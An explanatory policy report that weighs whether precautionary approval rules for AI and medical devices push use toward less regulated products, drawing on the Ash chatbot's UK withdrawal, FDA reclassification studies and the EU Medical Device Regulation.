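# The regulatory paradox: whether precautionary rules on AI lead to less regulated innovation over time

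## What the claim says and how it could be true

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defined a regulatory paradox in 1990 as a regulatory strategy that produces the opposite of its aim. Critics now say much the same about strict rules on artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that when developers must prove a product safe before anyone may use it, some give up and others build the same thing in a form the rules do not cover, so over time the public ends up with more of the less regulated products. The evidence for and against this comes mainly from medical devices, vehicle automation and, more recently, chatbots.

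A small British case fits the pattern the critics describe. Ash, a chatbot app for emotional support made by the New York company Slingshot AI, entered the UK in July 2025 and left in January 2026. Software with a medical purpose counts as a medical device in the UK and has to meet device standards, but Slingshot regarded Ash as a wellbeing product. Aguilar (2026), in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT*, a newsletter of the health news outlet STAT, reported that the company had told users it feared the app broke the rules. Aguilar added that the UK leaves makers little room to avoid device status by calling a product wellness. In a 2026 talk, Megan Coder of the Society for Digital Mental Health quoted the chief executive as saying there was no clear regulatory pathway for wellbeing products. On either account, Slingshot withdrew the app instead of taking it through the checks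 for a device. ChatGPT and other general-purpose chatbots, which people also use for emotional support, remained available.

Slingshot then emailed 7,415 former users an invitation to a survey and received 393 replies (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026, *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*). When asked which source of support they had relied on most since the withdrawal, 27.1% named a general-purpose AI tool and 26% said they had sought no support. Friends, family or a partner came next at 16.4%, then private therapists at 8.1% and the National Health Service at 4.9%.

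These figures may be biased, because all but one of the researchers worked for Slingshot, only 5.3% of those invited replied, and the people who replied had used the app for a median of 10 sessions, against 2 for those who did not. The questions about support also covered only the period after the withdrawal, so some of the people who named ChatGPT may already have been confiding in it before then.

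### Approval, oversight and liability

A government can step in before a product reaches the public, while people are using it, or after it has hurt someone.

Under pre-market approval, a product may not be sold or used until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe, and sometimes that it is beneficial. British law grades this requirement for medical devices by risk. According to a UK government call for evidence on AI in healthcare, makers of low-risk devices can certify their own products, while independent bodies check medium-risk and high-risk devices before they go on the market. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees the process in Great Britain.

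Whether software has to go through any of this depends largely on its intended use, which is what the maker says it is for. The MHRA's guidance for makers, *Digital mental health technology*, lists whether a product supports wellbeing or helps to treat a condition as one of two characteristics that matter for regulation. People can use a product for something other than its stated purpose. According to the MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), 37% of adults have used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, and some of those chatbots may fall under device law while others may not.

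Post-market oversight is supervision of a product after its release, through incident reports, inspections, recalls and fines. It lets regulators rely on evidence from real use, but people are exposed to the product before regulators have that evidence.

Liability is the duty to pay for harm a product causes, and courts enforce it after the harm occurs. Vendors can still be sued over products that fall outside the approval rules. Coder lists four American lawsuits, filed between October 2024 and November 2025, over the suicides of young people who had been talking to chatbots. Two are against OpenAI and two are against Character Technologies. She also notes that a vendor may face limited exposure to liability if it does not market its chatbot as a clinical tool, even when users rely on it as therapy. "Less regulated" is therefore a matter of degree. General-purpose chatbots avoid the approval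 step for devices, and perhaps part of the liability, but the law still applies to them.

### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

A precautionary rule restricts an activity before harm is shown and puts the burden of proof on the developer. Pre-market approval is the most common example. Such rules rest on the precautionary principle, which has no single agreed wording. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) ranks its versions from weak to strong. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations environment conference, contains a weak version. It states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, goes further. It calls for precaution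 even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. At the strong end, regulators must act on any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

Sunstein objects that the strong version forbids everything, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. If the regulator lets Ash stay, a user in crisis may get bad advice. If the regulator keeps it out, a user may turn to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, or to nobody. Both are possible risks to health, so the strong principle rules out both decisions and offers no way to choose between them. Sunstein argues that people think it gives guidance because they look at only some of the risks. They weigh losses more heavily than forgone gains, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and overlook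 what a rule does elsewhere in the system. He mentions that piling up margins of safety can lead people to switch to more dangerous products, as might happen if Ash were kept out.

Sunstein calls the weak versions of the precautionary principle unobjectionable and important, and most approval regimes are far from the strong version. They cover a defined class of products and ask for evidence up to a stated standard. He says of the burden of proof that everything depends on what the person who bears it has to show. His objection applies to a demand for proof that no harm will ever occur, but not to a demand for a trial of reasonable size.

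The objection also differs from the claim that precautionary rules backfire. Sunstein himself distinguishes it from the legal scholar Frank Cross's 1996 argument about the principle's perverse effects. Sunstein argues that the strong principle gives no direction at all, which is a logical claim. Whether a particular rule makes people less safe is an empirical question, so one could accept everything Sunstein says in 2003 and still find that a given approval rule works well.

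### What counts as a paradox

The stricter idea comes from Sunstein's 1990 article *Paradoxes of the Regulatory State*, which defines a regulatory paradox as a self-defeating strategy, one that brings about the reverse of what its makers intended. For example, a strict standard for new cars can keep older, dirtier ones on the road. Sunstein excludes rules that are bad policy only because their costs exceed their benefits, since even a wildly expensive rule may improve safety a little. He also excludes rules that have unwelcome side effects but achieve their purpose. An approval rule that raises prices and drives small firms out of business but reduces harm to patients is therefore not a paradox, though people can disagree about whether the protection justifies those effects.

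Much of the criticism of AI rules concerns what people lose when rules delay useful technology. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has argued for years for "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to try new technologies by default while the law deals with harm afterwards. He and Andrea O'Sullivan made the case for applying it to AI in Communications of the ACM's *Counterpoint* (2018). They begin with the paradox that policies meant to guarantee safety can leave people worse off than no policy would. They say, for example, that the US Food and Drug Administration's delay in approving misoprostol, a gastric ulcer drug, in the early 1980s led to up to 15,000 deaths. For driverless cars, they cite a model from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, in which a regulatory delay of 5% leads to 15,500 additional deaths and a delay of 25% to 112,400.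 These estimates are only as reliable as the assumption that the cars would be safer than human drivers over the period in question.

O'Sullivan and Thierer also warn of "global innovation arbitrage", in which developers move to countries whose laws treat them more favorably. This is closer to a true paradox than the drug example, because development continues under another country's rules.

Thierer also argues, in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), that makers find faults by experimenting, so a rule that stops experiments also stops them from discovering faults. An approval rule can therefore guard against harms that never happen while missing ones that nobody foresaw. He prefers remedies that apply after the event, such as lawsuits and recalls, but accepts precaution for autonomous weapons, and more generally where the harm is highly probable, irreversible, catastrophic or a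 direct threat to life. That exception is wider than it may look, since it could arguably cover a chatbot that talks to suicidal people.

Two Washington think tanks make related arguments. In a 2019 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin listed ten ways the precautionary principle undermines AI, including slower and more expensive development, lower quality, higher prices, fewer choices, less growth and weaker national competitiveness. The list does not include people coming to more harm because they switch to a product outside the rules. Joshua Levine's *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, likewise focuses on the projects and products that never appear. He objects in particular to any rule that would require approval each time a developer alters a model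 or uses it for a new task, and he says Colorado's AI law embraces the precautionary principle.

Levine's main evidence is a comparison with Europe. The seven largest American technology companies are worth twenty times as much as the seven largest in the European Union, and in 2023 American start-ups attracted 165% more venture capital than European ones. He calls European regulation a key culprit. The gap is real, but the two economies also differ in their capital markets, languages and industrial history, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of regulation. It also does not cover safety.

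Slingshot, the company behind the app Ash, may have given the clearest statement of the paradox. After Illinois restricted AI therapy, Slingshot blocked Ash's users there and urged them to write to their legislators. In a message quoted by Fortune (2025), it complained that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving the unregulated chatbots the law was aimed at "free to cause harm". The company was claiming that the law was self-defeating in Sunstein's sense, but it was also defending its own product.

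### Four premises

For the claim to hold in this strong form, four things have to be true.

1. Approval raises the cost and delay of the regulated form of a product.
2. A less regulated form serves the same need.
3. Enough activity moves to the less regulated form, at high enough risk, to outweigh the protection that the rule gives to everyone who stays inside it.
4. The gap between the two forms lasts or grows.

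Premise 3 describes displacement, in which development or use moves from a regulated form of a product to a less regulated one that serves the same need. People often treat evidence for one premise as if it settled the others. A study that finds approval expensive supports premise 1 but doesn't show whether anyone moved. Figures on the popularity of unregulated chatbots support premise 2 but don't show that the rule sent people there. An app that had been in the UK for about six months can explain at most a small fraction of the 37% of adults who have used a chatbot for their mental health, most of whom would presumably have done so under any device law.

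The words "over time" in the critics' claim depend on premise 4. Regulators can close a gap by extending a rule to more products, uses or firms, or by making approval quicker for the regulated form. If they do so within a year or two, the paradox is temporary. In November 2026, ten months after Ash left, the MHRA opened a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial scheme, to work out how to evaluate AI tools for mental health. Its effect on the gap is still unknown.

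The Ash case supports the first two premises moderately well. Slingshot says it left because of regulation, which is direct testimony, though from an interested party. Many of its users report using general-purpose chatbots, mostly for instant access (78.3% of those who did so) and low cost (73.9%), and only 18.5% because they found them more helpful than the alternatives. The case offers almost no evidence for premise 3. Stamatis and colleagues asked people how they felt and whether their access to support had worsened, but did not compare the harm that Ash and its substitutes cause. Of those who answered, 41.9% said their wellbeing over the past month had been worse than usual, but without a group that kept the app, we can't tell how many would have felt worse anyway.

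### Three outcomes under one phrase

"Less regulated innovation" can describe quite different events, and they bear on safety in different ways.

Developers may abandon products because of the cost of approval, as Levine fears. An abandoned product neither harms nor benefits anyone. A larger share of the remaining activity may then be less regulated, but only because the regulated part has shrunk. The public is less safe only if the abandoned product would have replaced something more dangerous.

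Activity may move to products or places the rule doesn't cover. Users take up a substitute, a developer relabels a medical product as a wellness one, or a company launches in another country. Eight of the 272 former Ash users whose written comments the researchers analysed had kept the app by using a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Such movement is the outcome that can make a rule self-defeating, and researchers can test for it only by tracking people or firms as they move outside the rule's coverage.

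The rules may instead be loosened later. Strict rules can provoke a political reaction, or regulators may find them unworkable and stop enforcing them. The form of AI they covered then becomes less regulated, without anyone having moved elsewhere. The evidence for this is in legislative and enforcement records, but it is hard to tell whether strictness caused the loosening or a new government would have loosened the rules anyway.

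### How much displacement would it take?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that with no rule a product causes 10 injuries per million uses. Under an approval rule, the approved form causes 4 per million and the form outside the rule causes 12. Let *s* be the share of use that moves outside, and suppose that total use stays the same. Injuries per million uses are then

4 × (1 − *s*) + 12 × *s* = 4 + 8*s*.

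This exceeds the original 10 only if *s* is greater than 6/8, so the rule raises total harm only if more than 75% of use moves outside it. If half moves, the result is 8 injuries per million, a fifth fewer than with no rule. In general, the break-even share is (N − I) / (O − I), where N is the harm with no rule, I the harm inside the rule and O the harm outside it. This share is very sensitive to O.

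| Injuries per million uses outside the rule | Share of use that must move before the rule raises total harm |
|---|---|
| 10 | none is enough |
| 12 | more than 75% |
| 16 | more than 50% |
| 34 | more than 20% |

The first row matters most because it shows that displacement alone never makes the rule self-defeating if the outside form is no worse than the product would have been with no rule. Even if everybody moves, injuries return to 10, so the rule has achieved nothing but added no harm. Critics therefore need to explain why products outside the rule would be more dangerous than products in the same market would have been without it.

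One such reason is selection. Imagine that, without the rule, careful makers account for half of all use, at 8 injuries per million, and careless makers account for the other half, at 12. The average is 10. If the rule leads all the careful makers to obtain approval and cut their rate to 4, while the careless ones stay outside the approval system at 12, the average falls to 8. If instead the careful makers find approval too expensive and leave, and all their users switch to the careless ones, the average rises to 12, although no single product has become more dangerous. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on whether careful makers apply or quit. Slingshot's complaint is, in effect, that it was a careful maker and quit.

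Lost benefits need to be counted separately. Using the same invented figures, we can assume that nobody moves to a less regulated product and that each million uses also prevents 20 illnesses. If approval makes half of all use disappear, injuries fall from 10 to 2, a gain of 8, but 10 illnesses go unprevented. With these numbers, the loss exceeds the gain once more than 37.5% of use disappears. Whether that is a paradox depends on what the rule was for. If it was meant to reduce injuries from the product, it succeeded, but the lost benefits outweighed the gain, a kind of failure that Sunstein leaves out of his definition. If it was meant to protect health, as drug and device laws generally claim to do, the unprevented illnesses count alongside the injuries, and the rule has defeated itself even though no users moved. The misoprostol example is an argument of this second kind.

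## Whether approval requirements reduce innovation in medical devices

The first premise, that approval makes the regulated form of a product cost more and take longer to reach the market, is easiest to test with medical devices. The United States has regulated devices according to their risk since 1976. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since moved some types of device to a less strict class and left similar ones where they were, so economists can compare the two groups. Europe has instead tightened its rules, but the evidence there comes mostly from manufacturers' reports about themselves.

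### The three classes and the cost of approval

The FDA sorts devices into more than 5,000 narrow types. For example, daily-wear soft contact lenses and extended-wear lenses are separate types. Each type belongs to one of three classes, which the economist Parker Rogers describes in detail in *Regulating the Innovators* (2025).

Class I, with about 41% of the FDA's product codes, covers low-risk devices such as tongue depressors. For nine in ten of these, the maker only has to register its facility. Class II, with about 56% of codes, covers moderate-risk devices. Their makers normally go through 510(k) review, which requires them to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. Class III, with about 2% of codes, covers devices that are high-risk or that the FDA knows too little about. These generally need premarket approval,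 which requires clinical evidence. A markedly new device goes into Class III by default, although since 1997 its maker has been able to ask for a lower class.

Rogers takes his cost figures from a 2010 survey by Josh Makower and colleagues. On average, a 510(k) clearance cost a firm $24 million and delayed its product by ten months. Premarket approval cost $75 million of the about $94 million that firms spent taking a product from concept to approval. The survey covered 204 mostly early-stage firms, which reported their own spending. A large manufacturer that clears small variations on its existing products probably pays much less.

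These costs matter most before a project begins. If a device would be worth $60 million to its maker before approval costs, 510(k) clearance would leave $36 million, and the project would go ahead. Premarket approval would turn that into a $15 million loss, so a firm that expected it would not start. With these average costs, the approval route determines whether projects worth between $24 million and $75 million go ahead.

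Delay and the risk of failure mean a device must earn even more to justify the cost of approval. If a firm discounts future income at 10% a year, income that arrives ten months late is worth about 8% less, which reduces the $60 million to about $55 million. If one application in five fails, a device that would be worth $90 million on the market is worth only $72 million on average when the firm has to decide, which is less than the cost of premarket approval. Small firms are affected most because they have to raise the money before they sell anything.

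This arithmetic explains how approval requirements can stop projects, but not how many they stop or whether those projects were any good. Testing can also raise demand by showing buyers which devices work.

### What happened when the FDA loosened its rules

Rogers collected the FDA's reclassifications from 1980 to 2015 and linked them to patents, device submissions, insurance claims and injury reports. He focused on two groups of devices. The FDA moved twelve device types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses, digital mammography systems and spinal fusion devices. It also moved a larger group from Class II to Class I, mostly in 1996 and 1998, including hospital beds and ventilator tubing. Rogers left out the Class III devices that manufacturers had petitioned to reclassify, since a firm may well petition when it already has a product planned. Patent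 filings for those devices jumped in the year of the announcement.

Device patenting was rising anyway, so comparing each device type before and after it changed class would be misleading. Rogers used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the background trend. Suppose patents on a device that changes class rise from 8 to 25 a year, while patents on similar devices that stay in their class rise from 8 to 13. Rogers would attribute 5 of the 17 extra patents to the background trend and the other 12 to the class change.

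He used a "stacked" version. Because the moves happened in different years, he built a separate comparison for each, with its own control devices, and estimated them all together. Otherwise a device that moved early could serve as a control for one that moved later, and its delayed response to its own move would distort the result. He ran the analysis with three sets of controls: devices with similar figures before the move, devices that treat similar conditions, and devices that the FDA moved only after his sample ended. The table gives his preferred results, which use the first set.

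| Per device type per year | Class III to II: before | Class III to II: effect | Class II to I: before | Class II to I: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.25 | +11.62 | 16.46 | +10.35 (not significant) |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.00 | no data | no data |
| Firms making their first FDA submission | 0.07 | +0.42 | no data | no data |
| New firms filing patents | 3.87 | +6.36 | 7.45 | +5.38 |
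| Reports of hospitalisation | 0.25 | +2.97 | 0.14 | −1.77 |
| Reports of death | 0.08 | +0.89 (weak) | 0.21 | −0.43 (weak) |

Moving device types from Class III to Class II increased patents by about 140% and submissions by about 315%, and the new patents were cited two to three times as often as earlier ones. A device type went from attracting a first-time firm about once every fourteen years to attracting one every two years. Firms with the least experience of FDA review increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced, although the inexperienced firms started from a much lower base. This is what one would expect if the cost of learning the approval process had been keeping newcomers out.

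The size of the patent effect depends on the method. In a statistical model that measures proportional change, the rise is about 80%. When Rogers used a language model to remove patents that did not describe devices, the effect shrank by about a third, which suggests that some of the growth was in complementary products such as drugs. Some of the jump in submissions was also not new invention, because firms could bring out products they had shelved or were already selling in Europe, where rules were then more lenient.

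The move from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on innovation. Patents rose by 62% relative to the matched controls, which is not statistically significant, but the rise was larger and significant relative to the other two sets of controls. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%. The price of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by about 27%. Rogers reports 32% because he reads a change in logarithms directly as a percentage. When professional medical coders, rather than a language model, matched devices to procedures, the estimated fall was only about 13%. Prices barely changed after the moves out of Class III, but Rogers could link only three of those twelve device types to procedures.

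For these devices, the evidence suggests that easing the rules caused the increase in innovation. Reclassified and control devices had followed similar trends for a decade beforehand, and the main result holds when the controls are changed. The timing of reclassification was also hard to predict. For contact lenses, it took the FDA nearly ten years, largely because the key data were in manufacturers' confidential applications. Rogers also found no change in patenting on similar device types. If strict rules had mainly pushed inventors into those devices, one would expect some to return when the rules eased. This suggests the rules suppressed projects more than they displaced them, although twelve cases are too few to rule out a modest shift.

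These were all established types of device that the FDA judged safe enough for a less strictly regulated class. The estimates are weak evidence of what would happen if the FDA relaxed the rules for a device nobody had used before, or for the riskiest devices in a class.

### What happened to safety

Rogers writes in his abstract that severe adverse events did not increase, but his results for the move from Class III to Class II are less reassuring. Compared with the matched controls, reports of hospitalisation rose by almost three a year per device type, from one every four years, a statistically significant increase. Compared with the other two sets of controls, the increase is about the same size but less precisely measured. Reports of death and life-threatening events show no consistent, significant change.

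Submissions quadrupled, so far more patients were probably using these devices, and the number of injury reports would have risen even if each device had been as safe as before. Rogers could not correct for this because too few of the twelve device types matched procedures in the insurance data.

After device types moved from Class II to Class I, serious events fell relative to the controls. Rogers estimates that reports of hospitalisation were 61–71% lower than they would otherwise have been. The estimated difference is 1.77 reports a year, but the reclassified device types started with only 0.14, so much of it must come from a rise among the controls. The FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, around the time of the moves, and Rogers accepts that this probably inflates the effect. However, reports from people other than manufacturers also fell, as did injuries per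 procedure for the 15 device types where he could calculate them. From about seven years after the moves, the reclassified devices had about half as many recalls as the controls.

One of Rogers's two explanations for why less review could mean fewer injuries is that liability replaced review. In the early 1990s, Class II clearance often protected a manufacturer from lawsuits under state law, but Class I devices had no such protection. A firm whose device moved to Class I no longer paid for review but became easier to sue. Large firms had the most to lose, because a small firm can escape a huge judgment through bankruptcy, and the safety gains were indeed concentrated among large firms. In 2015, the FDA moved more than 200 additional device types to Class I with little change in their exposure to lawsuits, and their safety did not change.

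However, some of the extra liability exposure would have come without any reclassification. In 1996, the year of the first big group of reclassifications, the Supreme Court's decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* weakened liability protection for Class II devices in general.

The other explanation is maturity. Early in a device's life, manufacturers and regulators are discovering how it fails, and testing before sale teaches them a lot. Later, the failures are well known and technical standards cover them. Rogers compared each move's effect on safety with the number of years since the device type first appeared. On his fitted lines, the move from Class III to Class II stops making the mix of reported events more severe when the device type is about 30 years old, and the move from Class II to Class I at about 63. Devices that rely on modern AI are far younger than either threshold. The thresholds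 are rough, since they rest on few cases and partly on dates that a language model supplied. Still, they imply that the large gains in innovation from easing the rules on a young technology may come with more serious injuries.

### Pioneers and unclear rules

Ariel Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied approvals of high-risk devices between 1977 and 2007. She found that pioneers, the first devices of their kind, spent 34% longer in the approval process than the competitors that followed them. The difference was 7.2 months, so a follower waited about 21 months and a pioneer about 28. She estimated that the extra wait cost more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market, or $6.7 million according to Fierce Biotech's *Study*, a trade press report.

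Pioneers and followers take the same formal route, so stricter requirements can't explain the gap between them. Stern found that approval times also had little to do with how unfamiliar the technology was to reviewers. Another possible explanation is uncertainty about the application. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a study of medical software, describes this as a lack of guidance on what to submit and how the regulator will judge clinical trials. Approval times fell meaningfully once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device. Part of the burden of approval therefore comes from not knowing what the regulator wants, and regulators can reduce that uncertainty without lowering the standard. Slingshot's chief executive similarly complained about the lack of a clear pathway for Ash.

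The delay seems to affect who innovates. Private firms with revenues under $500 million accounted for 14% of follow-on devices but only 7% of new ones, according to Fierce Biotech. *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, a Smith School of Business summary of the same research, reports that the share of financially constrained firms is 25–52% lower among pioneers than among followers. This is an association, and small firms may avoid new markets for other reasons, such as the cost of persuading surgeons to try something unfamiliar. But it fits Rogers's finding that small and inexperienced firms respond most when rules ease.

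### Europe's stricter regulation

The European Union (EU) adopted its Medical Device Regulation in 2017 and began to apply it in 2021. The regulation requires stronger clinical evidence, puts many existing products into higher-risk classes, and makes manufacturers recertify devices they were already selling. Independent assessors known as notified bodies issue the certificates, and the EU has fewer of these bodies than under the old rules.

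Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026), in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, reviewed 93 documents on these rules and graded the evidence for their effects. The best-measured effect is on the time certification takes. In a 2024 survey by the trade association MedTech Europe, device makers reported an average of 19 to 22 months, with administrative steps before and after the technical review taking up a substantial part of that. The survey was voluntary, and its figures for the separate stages do not quite add up to its totals.

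What the regulation did to the supply of devices is much less certain, because nobody has counted withdrawals device by device. The available figures come from asking manufacturers:

- In a 2026 survey of 35 digital health companies, *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers*, eight had discontinued at least one product because of the regulation and six had cancelled a launch. Six were withdrawing at least one product from the EU while selling it elsewhere, and ten were planning or considering closure.
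- Surveys cited in *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality*, a 2026 German study, suggest that withdrawals may affect between 6% and 30% of devices. The study uses this range to model deaths from lost devices, so its results inherit the fivefold uncertainty.
- The European Commission has run repeated surveys of manufacturers and notified bodies since 2023. They record that products disappear, most often old or low-volume ones, but can't be linked to individual certificates.

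*Medical device regulation and dialysis practice*, by a group of European dialysis specialists, reports that niche devices have disappeared from the market and that children with kidney disease face critical shortages. This is testimony from experts who use the products, and it doesn't establish how common such losses are elsewhere.

Companies with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey about regulation, and a manufacturer may blame the rules for dropping a product that was unprofitable anyway. There is also no comparison group of similar devices that were not subject to the regulation. The European evidence therefore shows a sequence of events and a plausible reason for it, whereas Rogers can come close to showing a cause.

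There is even less evidence on launches. Azamatov and colleagues cite one 2026 survey in which manufacturers increasingly sought their first approval outside the EU. They also discuss an economic model of the patent protection lost during long assessments, which is lost because patents run from the date of filing, even before the product is on sale. In that model, three extra years of protection for Class III devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%, or total effort by about 6% once the US market is included. These are estimates for a hypothetical remedy, and nobody has checked them against actual research spending.

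A company that launches first in the United States still faces approval rules there, so European patients may wait longer without any growth in less regulated products. Azamatov and colleagues report a pattern that looks more like displacement. Digital health and wearables, which are mostly in the lowest-risk classes or outside the device rules, are growing by about 15–20% a year, compared with 4–8% for implants. But new markets usually grow faster than old ones, and no study they reviewed separates that from the effect of regulation.

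The European Commission has accepted much of the criticism. On 16 December 2025 it proposed a revision after an evaluation found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices, according to Amand-Eeckhout's (2026) briefing for the European Parliament's research service. The Commission expects savings of €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administration, according to EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025). The proposal would change how long certificates last, accept more kinds of clinical data and put some devices into lower classes, according to *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. It would also create a lighter standard for "well-established technologies", an idea that Rogers's findings on maturity support. Breakthrough devices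 and devices for rare diseases would get priority review.

In November 2026 the proposal was still before the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents member governments. They had already rejected a part that would have exempted AI-enabled devices from most of the high-risk requirements in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Those devices will have to meet both sets of rules, but the AI obligations now start in August 2028 instead of August 2027.

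A separate regulation will set maximum times for each stage of certification from February 2027. If the stages run one after another, the limits add up to 260 days, well under half of what manufacturers report now, although notified bodies can pause the count a limited number of times. It is unclear whether they have enough staff to meet the limits. From 2028 they must publish their median times and costs, which will give researchers figures that don't come from manufacturers. Manufacturers have had to register devices in an EU database since May 2026, which should eventually make it possible to count withdrawals.

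### Strict rules for new products and the survival of old ones

When approval stops or delays a new device, patients often get an older one. Sunstein describes the same danger with cars, where a strict standard keeps older, dirtier ones on the road. This is the second of his regulatory paradoxes, that strict control of new risks can increase total risk. New products become scarcer and more expensive, so people replace their old ones later. Lawmakers often exempt products already on the market from the new standard, which widens the gap between old and new products.

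The economist Sam Peltzman made an early empirical study of a related argument in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He examined the 1962 American law that required companies to prove a drug effective, as well as safe, before selling it. Roughly 40 new drugs a year reached the market before the law, and about 16 a year did afterwards. Peltzman used data from before 1962 to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and concluded that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained by avoiding ineffective ones.

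Peltzman's design is weaker than Rogers's. The law covered all new drugs at once, so he had no comparison group. A dwindling supply of research ideas would have produced a similar decline in new drugs, and the thalidomide disaster, which helped to pass the law, may by itself have made companies more cautious. He measured only the loss of new drugs, while Sunstein's paradox also requires the older products people keep using to be more dangerous than the new ones would have been.

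American device law meets some of the conditions for the paradox. Many Class III types that were on sale before 1976 never had to go through premarket approval, while a markedly new device starts in Class III. The 510(k) route also favors devices that resemble existing products. By Makower's averages, a firm saves about $50 million by staying close enough to an old design to qualify. This gives firms a reason to prefer older designs even when a new one would be safer, though it doesn't prove that the older designs are more dangerous.

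The EU requires old devices to meet the new standard too, which avoids a permanent exemption but leads manufacturers to drop products that aren't worth recertifying. To prevent shortages, it has repeatedly extended the deadlines. Many older devices can stay on sale under their old certificates until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class. Until then, they compete with new devices that have to meet the stricter standard.

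The paradox lasts longer when old products are replaced more slowly. In a hypothetical hospital system, 1,000 old devices cause 10 injuries a year. Without a strict rule, new devices would cause 6 injuries a year per 1,000, and hospitals would replace a fifth of the old stock each year. Under the rule, new devices would cause 4 injuries a year per 1,000, but they would cost more, so hospitals would replace a tenth of the old stock each year.

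Without the rule, injuries fall to 6 a year by the end of year five and stay there. With the rule, they are still at 7 then, but they drop below 6 late in year seven and reach 4 by the end of year ten. Total injuries over the decade are 70 either way, and from then on the rule prevents 2 a year. In this example, the strict rule compares better as time passes. It would compare worse if the price gap kept some old devices in service indefinitely, or if a better generation of devices arrived before the replacement was complete and the rule delayed those too.

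## Health software that falls outside device rules

A maker can avoid the cost of premarket approval in two ways. It can show that its product resembles a device already on the market and use the less demanding 510(k) route, or it can describe the product so that it does not count as a device. Both options are relevant to the second and third premises, about less regulated substitutes and the harm they do.

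### The lighter route inside the rules

Almost every medical device that uses AI reaches the American market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which relies on comparison with an earlier device, known as a predicate. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 FDA authorisations up to June 2026, of which 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k). Another 40 used the De Novo route, for new devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate, and 21 had premarket approval. A De Novo device can itself serve as a predicate, and 22 of the 40 opened categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more products.

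Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Some of these are new versions of existing products, but the growth suggests that device rules have not stifled medical AI in general. About three-quarters of the authorisations are in radiology, where hospitals buy the software, and consumer products are a different market.

The predicate need not use AI. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* that 50 of the 141 distinct predicates for AI devices authorised by the FDA in 2024 were conventional products. The median 510(k) review took 151 days, compared with 372 for De Novo, so a firm has good reason to look for a predicate.

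Equivalence to an earlier device is also weak evidence that patients do better. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the devices to registered trials, and only three to a trial that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. They relied partly on trial numbers in the FDA's summaries, so they probably missed some trials. They also note that the FDA monitors devices through reports that are not public.

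The best-known failure of this route is DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant. It was one of the older Class III types that could still use 510(k), and the FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the implant back through 95 earlier devices. The clearance relied on similarities to earlier hips in three features, but no earlier hip had combined all three, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). The chain ended in three hips from before 1976 that had long since left the market because they failed so often.

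By 2010 the registry for England and Wales was reporting that about 13% of ASR hips needed replacing within five years, several times the usual rate. DePuy withdrew the implant voluntarily. Ardaugh and his co-authors think a trial might have caught the problem, since the high replacement rate showed up in Australian data within nine months. They also found that a device recalled voluntarily could still serve as a predicate. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a recalled predicate.

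This is a single case, known because it went badly, so we can't infer from it how often chains of equivalence fail. It counts against the view that lighter rules are safer, because the harm came through the lighter route. But the critics can also cite it, since the same route gives makers a reason to stay close to old designs.

### How intended use decides what counts as a device

American law defines a device by its purpose. The definition covers articles intended for use in diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Two apps with identical code can therefore have different legal status if they are intended for different uses.

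Examples in the FDA's guidance *General Wellness* (2026) show how fine the distinction can be. The wellness policy doesn't cover an app that claims to help treat an anxiety disorder. It does cover an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety" as part of a healthy lifestyle. It also covers an app that promises relaxation without mentioning a disorder.

Congress created part of this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, under which software for a healthy lifestyle is not a device if it is unrelated to disease. FDA policy goes further. If a product is intended only for general wellness and carries low risk, the agency does not intend to examine whether it is a device, or to enforce the device requirements if it is one.

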